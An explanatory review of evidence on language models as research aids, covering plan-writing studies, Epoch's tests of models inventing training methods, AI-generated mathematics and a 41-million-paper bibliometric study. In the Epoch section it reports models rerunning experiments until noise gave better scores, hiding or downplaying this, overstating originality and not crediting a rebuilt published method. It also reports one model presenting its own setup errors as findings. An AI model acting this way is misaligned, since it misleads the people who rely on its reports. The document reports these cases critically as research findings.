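Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models turn a researcher's existing idea into a plan, using the eight physics projects that Hell and colleagues had used to compare reference lists. For each project, an expert wrote a one-page plan from a title, a background paragraph and a goal. Between June and September 2025, students from outside the project's specialty gave the same three items to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3, and kept each model's first answer unchanged.

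Four physicists on the team scored the 32 plans blind from 1 to 5 for clarity, methods, resources, and feasibility. The human plans averaged 3.52 and the models' plans 3.51. The scores don't measure novelty, because the human and model plans were based on the same ideas, but they suggest that mid-2025 models could draft a short plan about as well as a graduate student or postdoc.

The averages are equal, but the results varied widely between projects. The reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, and one weak human plan, which scored 2.4, pulled the human average down. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the quality of the human plan and the models' advantage over it. The correlation is less informative than it looks, because the advantage is the models' average score minus the human score. If the models' plans had all scored the same, it would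 have been −1. It mainly shows that the quality of the human plans varied more from project to project than the average of the three models' plans.

The physicists correctly identified the source of 79% of the models' plans and 72% of the human ones. The clues they described resemble the complaint about general answers. The models' plans tended to have round-number timelines, long lists of tools, no citations and methods that did not fit the project, while human plans named particular papers and used the slang of the field. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, identified the source of all 32 plans and gave similar reasons, such as the exact laser pulse energies in a human plan.

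The physicists did not mark the models' plans down much for being generic. Only one of the four criteria, the one for methods, covers generic choices. On that criterion, the human plans scored 3.72 and the models' plans 3.46. A scoring form that gave more weight to specific choices might have produced a different overall result.

The two newer models also scored the plans, and both gave the machine-written ones almost a full point more than the human ones (4.47 against 3.59 for Claude, and 4.41 against 3.47 for ChatGPT). Liu and colleagues call this a bias, but the scores only show that the models disagreed with four physicists, who also disagreed among themselves. Nobody carried out the plans to find out who was right. Still, the gap was largest for clarity, where the machine-written plans got nearly full marks, and smallest for methods, so polish probably explains much of it. A model used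 to choose among another model's ideas will probably favor the polished ones.

### Newer models that test their own ideas

Recent models can also run experiments, so evaluators can let them develop an idea and measure whether it works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. For comparison, the evaluators used a method recently published by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper on that method.

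On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's improvement. It also made training much slower, and adjusting for the slowdown reduces the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from techniques the model already knew. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5's notes described this as fishing, but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also presented the methods as more original than they were. Readers who judged the ideas by these descriptions would have been badly misled, much like the reviewers who scored proposals in 2024.

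The test sets a high bar because the human method was a published success that most researchers, given the same task and computing time, would probably not have matched either. Owen and Bye report only one such comparison, so the 15% could change a lot with a different target.

Newer models had probably seen the paper in training, so their results provided a separate check on whether coming up with ideas was the main obstacle. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so knowing the right idea was not enough, and some of the shortfall in the main test must come from difficulty carrying ideas out.

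Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found similar results when they tested models on Epoch staff's own tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble designing experiments to pursue them. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

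A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Users may be able to partly correct the reliance on first attempts by asking for several approaches and a comparison before the model starts work. But the models also preferred their own output to better human work, so leaving the comparison to them is risky.

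Letting many agents work together has not solved the problem so far. Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents. The agents posted 936 studies to a shared server, with code and data, and reviewed each other's work. They were often careful. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, in contrast to the write-ups in Epoch's test. But the agents produced few new ideas, and their work, though rigorous, was less novel than human research, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026).

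The set-up may have limited the novelty. People chose the research topics, and most of the experiments trained or probed fairly small language models. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so the society was less varied than you might expect from its size.

### A good idea and a varied set

The 2024 experiment shows that a model can produce ideas that specialists find novel and still repeat itself constantly. Only about 5% of its 4,000 ideas per topic remained after duplicates were removed. The share of new ideas fell as the system kept writing, until almost everything it added was a repeat. Each reviewer saw only two to seven proposals, so none of them could have noticed the repetition.

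The true amount of repetition is uncertain. The system counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding similarity to any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8. The team chose that threshold after reading sample pairs, but a small error rate adds up over thousands of comparisons. If any two different ideas had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring above 0.8, the last of 4,000 ideas would have a 98% chance of matching at least one earlier idea by accident. Real errors would not be independent, but a distinct idea is still more likely to be wrongly marked as a duplicate as the pool grows, so 200 is probably too low a count of distinct ideas.

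There is also no human figure to compare it with. A group of specialists who had to produce 4,000 ideas about prompting for factual accuracy would repeat themselves a lot too.

In a 2024 experiment with short stories, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser let some of the writers get story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated those writers' stories as more creative on average, but the stories also resembled each other more than the ones written without help. Fiction is very different from physics, but ideas could become more alike in any group that consults the same model.

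In research, the loss of variety in ideas could outweigh an improvement in their quality. Suppose that 20 laboratories each pursue a different idea, and that each idea has an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. Now suppose that a model gives all 20 laboratories the same idea, which has a 20% chance of working. Each laboratory's chance of success doubles, but the idea works for all of them or none, so the chance of any success falls to 20%. Real laboratories would adapt the idea in different ways, which would reduce this effect.

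*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) applies this distinction to science by comparing the distribution of models' ideas with that of ideas in published papers. This is a better way to study variety than scoring proposals one at a time. Published papers are a biased standard, though, because they mostly contain ideas that worked and that reviewers accepted. A model's ideas could differ from them because it proposes the kinds of ideas that fail and go unpublished.

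### Ways to get more varied ideas

Asking for a very large number of ideas produces some unusual ones, but also many duplicates. The system in the 2024 study kept repeating itself even though the prompt listed the titles of all earlier ideas and told the model to avoid them. Listing the answers to avoid worked better when Kirsten and colleagues asked models to name chemists, perhaps because it is easier to tell whether a name is new than whether a research idea is.

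The system also varied the papers in each prompt, which contained the titles and abstracts of ten papers drawn at random from those Claude had ranked highest for the topic. This did not prevent the repetition either. All of those papers were directly relevant to the topic, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from less closely related ones. A specialist could try adding a paper from a neighboring field, though the resulting ideas may be less feasible, and none of these studies tested for that.

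Mixing models from different companies has limited benefit because their answers are often similar, as Jiang and colleagues found for open-ended requests. It can also lower the average quality. In the physics study, reviewers gave DeepSeek's plans 3.74 and ChatGPT's 3.25, so adding ChatGPT's plans to DeepSeek's would have lowered the average. Asking for a list of answers with probabilities made jokes and stories more varied, but nobody in these studies tried it on research ideas.

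All of these methods produce many suggestions that someone has to sort. When Si chose from the pool by hand, only 17 of the 49 choices matched Claude's, and the hand-picked ideas scored slightly higher on average on all five measures. More candidates therefore need not mean worse ideas if a knowledgeable person chooses among them. But reviewers spent 32 minutes on each proposal, and at that rate reading 200 would take more than 100 hours, about as long as carrying out one of the projects.

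Having a model sort the ideas saves that time but brings back the preference for polished text. Automated reviews of papers also focus on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do, according to research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. Sorting is much easier in mathematics, where a program can check a proof and models have already found new theorems. The only reliable way to check the prompting ideas was to run the experiments.

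## What researchers report and what the publication record shows

The best evidence that language models can help at the frontier of a field comes from researchers' accounts of their own projects. These accounts have no control group, but some describe new results that other people can check. Most of the impressive ones come from mathematics and theoretical computer science.

### Old solutions to open problems

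The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. Epoch AI counts 1,217 problems on the site, 652 of them listed as unsolved. Bloom can't have read every paper in mathematics, so a problem listed as unsolved may already have a published solution.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave ChatGPT one of the open problems and learned from its response that a paper with a solution existed. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then used the same method to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

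eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the story grew. Sellke's post was fairly modest and described the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found papers that he had not known about. As The Decoder explains, Weil's wording made it sound as if GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself. Weil later deleted the post.

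Some of the criticism was misleading too. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own. According to Sawhney, ChatGPT had told him there was a reference, so the false claim of originality came from Weil.

The model did well at literature search in this episode, finding papers that the person who maintains the list had missed. But the task was easier than surveying a field, because an Erdős problem is an exact statement and agents do much better with a specific claim than with a broad topic. The search also needed to find only one paper with a proof, so missing other relevant work didn't matter. Ten successes don't show how many published solutions the model failed to find.

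According to a list started by the mathematician Terence Tao, AI tools have helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column. Most of that help was literature search, though in many cases the models combined existing theorems into a solution. François Charton, an engineer at a company that builds AI for mathematics, told Physics World that language models "have proven their worth at literature search", for example by finding similar problems or proofs in older papers.

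### Three cases from Google

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes projects in which researchers worked with Google's models, mostly on theoretical computer science. They usually used an internal version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of proof at once and can combine them before answering.

One project concerned Steiner trees. A Steiner tree is the shortest network that connects a set of points, and it may branch at extra points. The researchers conjectured that, among sets of points that represent graphs, the network is shortest when the points form a regular simplex, in which every point is equally far from every other, as in an equilateral triangle.

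The model found a way to map the points of any such graph to the corners of a simplex without moving any two points further apart. It then used the Kirszbraun extension theorem, a little-known result which guarantees that such a map extends to the rest of the space without increasing any distance. The proof applies the extended map to the shortest network for the original points, including its branching points. No link gets longer, and the result still connects the corners of the simplex, so the shortest network for the simplex can't be longer than the original one.

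In a second project, researchers studied approximate solutions to Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. They had posed their question in terms of a set of separate vectors. The model restated it in terms of spreading a continuous distribution over a sphere, then applied the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which comes from a different branch of mathematics.

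In the third case, the model reviewed a recent cryptography preprint that claimed a major advance, a way to use a standard security assumption to build very short proofs that a computation is correct. The model found that the paper's definition required perfect consistency, while its construction achieved only statistical consistency, which allows rare failures. The flaw invalidated the claim, and human readers had at first missed it.

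The researchers guided the model, and experts checked the results. Woodruff and colleagues write that a model rarely solves a deep open problem in a single attempt. They advise dividing the problem into smaller statements, supplying an outline of the proof if possible, and pointing out each mistake specifically. For the cryptography paper, the researchers told the model to write a review, check that review for invented faults, and then refine it repeatedly. Ordinary prompts had often produced superficial reviews, so at least for this task, some of the shallowness came from the prompt.

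One of the cuprate panel's complaints was that NotebookLM left out the ultrasound papers because they never mention quantum critical points. The best counterexample is the Steiner tree case, in which Gemini found a relevant theorem from a different field even though the theorem's wording would not reveal why it was relevant. The Gemini model was newer and did far more reasoning, so the two cases don't allow a fair comparison between fields, but the Steiner tree case shows that language models are not limited to matching words.

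### Ideas that researchers credit to the model

On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight, such as length, that connects every point in a network. "Linear time" means the running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. A method that uses random choices had already achieved this, but the best method without them was very slightly slower. Computer scientists had tried to close that gap for decades.

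Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the team's account of its proof. The main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers verified the proof, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, adds that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the same problem.

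This is much stronger evidence about ideas than a high novelty score from a reviewer. Many able people had looked for this idea and not found it, and the proof shows that it works. GPT-6.2 Astra had also been post-trained as an assistant, which evidently did not prevent it from having an original idea. The case is weaker evidence about choosing what to work on, since specialists had long known the problem was important.

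OpenAI had released a far larger set on October 6, 2026, containing 722 papers by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI puts the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Within the same year, many problems no longer needed the long dialogues that Woodruff and colleagues had recommended.

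*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, and most of the others were general proofs. For 42%, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired another 14. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics.

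Some of the results contradicted what specialists expected. In 2007, Greg Kuperberg and Aaronson asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any quantum operation efficiently with the help of a suitable "oracle", an imaginary device that instantly answers a certain kind of question. The model proved that it could. Most of Aaronson's colleagues had expected the opposite, he writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), so the model was not limited to producing the conventional answer.

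One of the papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even a slight improvement on the standard approximate solution is extremely hard to compute. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years, and Aaronson published the messages she sent him on the night of the release. She called the central construction completely new and "bizarre", and said the paper was impossible to read without help from AI. She also said it named earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and that its citations were "often irrelevant and confusing".

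These were one reader's first impressions, but she knows the literature on this problem as well as almost anyone. They suggest that a model can produce an excellent idea and still relate it badly to earlier research. This combination would be hard to notice in a field without proofs, where a reader must judge the idea by the written argument.

In November, Anthropic released a model's proof that a quantity called the permanent, unlike the similar-looking determinant, has no efficient formula of a certain kind. OpenAI released its own model's proof of the same theorem later that day. From what Aaronson had understood so far, the two proofs used similar techniques. One pair of proofs isn't enough to tell whether this is because the problem has only one natural solution or because the models approach mathematics in similar ways, as they do when writing metaphors.

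### Why proofs are a favourable case

If every step of a proof is valid, the theorem is true, no matter who or what wrote the proof or how strange its approach is. In Lean, a computer checks the steps, and people only need to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. There was no comparable way to check the research ideas that looked worse once people carried them out.

A low success rate is acceptable when a program can check the answers. Suppose a model reaches the right idea in 1% of its attempts. A hundred attempts then have a 63% chance of including it at least once, and three hundred have a 95% chance. If a program rejects the failures, a mathematician has to read only the attempts that pass. Without such a program, someone has to read all three hundred and may not recognize the right idea.

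Repeated attempts with a reliable check also reduce the effect of a narrow model. Preference training can make a good but unusual answer rare, but this method will recover it as long as its probability isn't too small. Developers can also train models on checkable problems.

A dispute about the cuprates has no equivalent check. No program can determine whether the ultrasound experiments belong in a review of quantum critical points, or whether one group's measurement deserves more weight than another's. New experiments may take years to settle such questions. A model can therefore repeat a poor judgment thousands of times with nothing in its training or the user's software to correct it.

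Aaronson, in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), describes current AI as better than most people at most intellectual tasks "that are well-defined enough to judge". That condition excludes much of what specialists want from a literature review. Marcus, a critic of the industry, makes a similar point about the October results in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026). He says they might be a step towards general intelligence, or might come from clever use of Lean and artificial training data, with no benefit outside fields where a computer can check the answer.

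The strong version of that second possibility looks doubtful. Models found the Erdős papers, the Kirszbraun theorem and the flaw in the cryptography preprint without a formal checker to guide each search, and all three tasks partly involved reading and connecting literature. But an expert could confirm each result, and none of the tasks required judging which of several defensible views of a field is the most reasonable.

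Bloom told Physics World that AI seems to do much better at some types of mathematics than others, so checkable results alone are not enough for AI to do well.

### Failed attempts

Researchers publish a case report when something has worked. Someone who asks a model for a proof, gets nonsense and gives up after an hour has nothing to publish, so published successes can show what a model can do but not how often it succeeds. A further problem with the Google cases is that many of the researchers work for the company that makes the model, though this doesn't make the proofs less valid.

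OpenAI disclosed that it had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). The model produced a publishable result for 372 of them, or about 9%. It fully solved 63% of those 372, which is about 234 problems, or about 6% of the total.

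For major open problems this is a remarkable rate, since most mathematicians never solve one. A researcher interested in one particular problem would still have been left without a solution about nine times in ten. The rate also depends on which problems OpenAI chose. That may be one reason an earlier announcement by the company gave a much higher figure, 45%, according to Leech and colleagues.

How the other attempts failed matters to users. A user loses a few hours of waiting when an attempt ends with no claimed proof, but an expert may lose several days to a convincing false one. The total of 4,000 doesn't separate these two kinds of failure. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, all of them successes, so the summaries don't show how the other attempts failed either.

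Other fields would benefit from the same kind of count. A physics group could record every question it asks an assistant over a year, note which answers changed what it did, and publish the whole list. Unlike a collection of success stories, the list would show how often a suggestion is worth following, and making it would take little work.

### Time saved on reviews

The most common claim about AI in ordinary literature work is that it saves time. *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (Times Higher Education, December 2026) reports on a paper by academics at the University of Oxford and Imperial College London. They estimate that AI could make literature reviews nearly 20 times faster, but that people will still have to oversee the work to ensure accuracy.

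At that rate, a review that takes three 40-hour weeks would take about six hours. This is plausible for searching and sorting, because a program can screen thousands of abstracts while a person reads a few dozen. Checking is harder to speed up. When Lahlou and colleagues had Claude write a review of only 1,500 words, one of them spent eight hours finding and filling the gaps. If a researcher needed eight hours to check those six hours' work, the whole review would be about nine times faster rather than 20 times faster.

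The value of the time saved also depends on the purpose of the review. Some reviews apply fixed criteria to many papers, and a person can check the results by repeating the work on a sample. In other reviews, the researcher reads partly to learn the field. A tool that removes the reading then also removes some of that learning, a loss that a measure of hours saved would not include.

### Output and topics in 41 million papers

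Publications might show how AI affects research as a whole. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a small language model to recognize papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts, and its classifications agreed well with experts' judgements. It identified 310,957 papers (0.75% of the total).

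Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. They also became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier, but papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics.

To measure that range, the team turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding. They drew 1,000 AI papers from a field and measured the distance from the group's centre to its farthest paper. They did the same with 1,000 papers that did not use AI, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

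The team describes its data as mainly covering decades of conventional machine learning, so this result does not prove that chatbots make science more uniform. The most common methods include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which find patterns in measurements or images. Language models also rank among the most frequently used methods, but their widespread use began only in 2023, and the team calls its analysis of that period preliminary.

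The method would also miss most AI-assisted literature work. A biologist who uses ChatGPT to find papers or suggest a hypothesis has little reason to mention it in the title or abstract, so the study would count the resulting paper as "non-AI". Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they miss subtle and unmentioned uses. Their "non-AI" papers from 2024 probably include many whose authors consulted a language model, and the study can't show whether doing so affected the choice of topic.

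Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics studied, but even for the older tools their result doesn't establish this, because they compared AI papers with other papers rather than science before AI with science after it. A narrow group of AI papers would shrink the overall range only if scientists abandoned more unusual topics to write them. Papers that share a method may also look more alike than papers in general because their titles and abstracts share some vocabulary. Comparing AI papers with papers that share a different method, such as electron microscopy, would show how much of the 4.63% is specific to AI.

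The team attributes the narrowing to AI being easiest to use where data are plentiful. They found that where scientists adopted AI was related to the availability of data, but almost unrelated to a topic's popularity or funding. This is quite different from the worry that language models will give many researchers the same suggestion. A model trained on protein structures draws scientists to proteins because the data are there, however varied its answers are.

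Another finding is closer to that worry. Papers that cite the same AI paper cite each other 22% less than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many scientists gather around a popular result but pay little attention to one another, and some do overlapping work. One would expect a similar pattern if researchers in different laboratories began taking ideas from the same assistant, so the measure could be useful for studying language models later.

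The study also can't show that using AI caused the career benefits. Well-funded and ambitious scientists may adopt new tools earlier and would have published more anyway. Part of the gap could also come from how the team classified scientists. It counted anyone who had published a paper using AI as an AI user, and prolific scientists have more chances to publish one. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, 7% of scientists with ten papers would count as AI users, compared with 26% of those with 40 papers, even if AI had no effect on anyone's output.

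Hao and colleagues tried to account for such differences by comparing scientists with similar early careers, and the advantage remained. This makes it more likely that AI contributed something, though they conclude that they cannot fully identify the causal link. A stronger design would follow researchers before and after they gained access to an assistant, along with a similar group who gained access later, and compare the range of topics the two groups chose while only the first had access.
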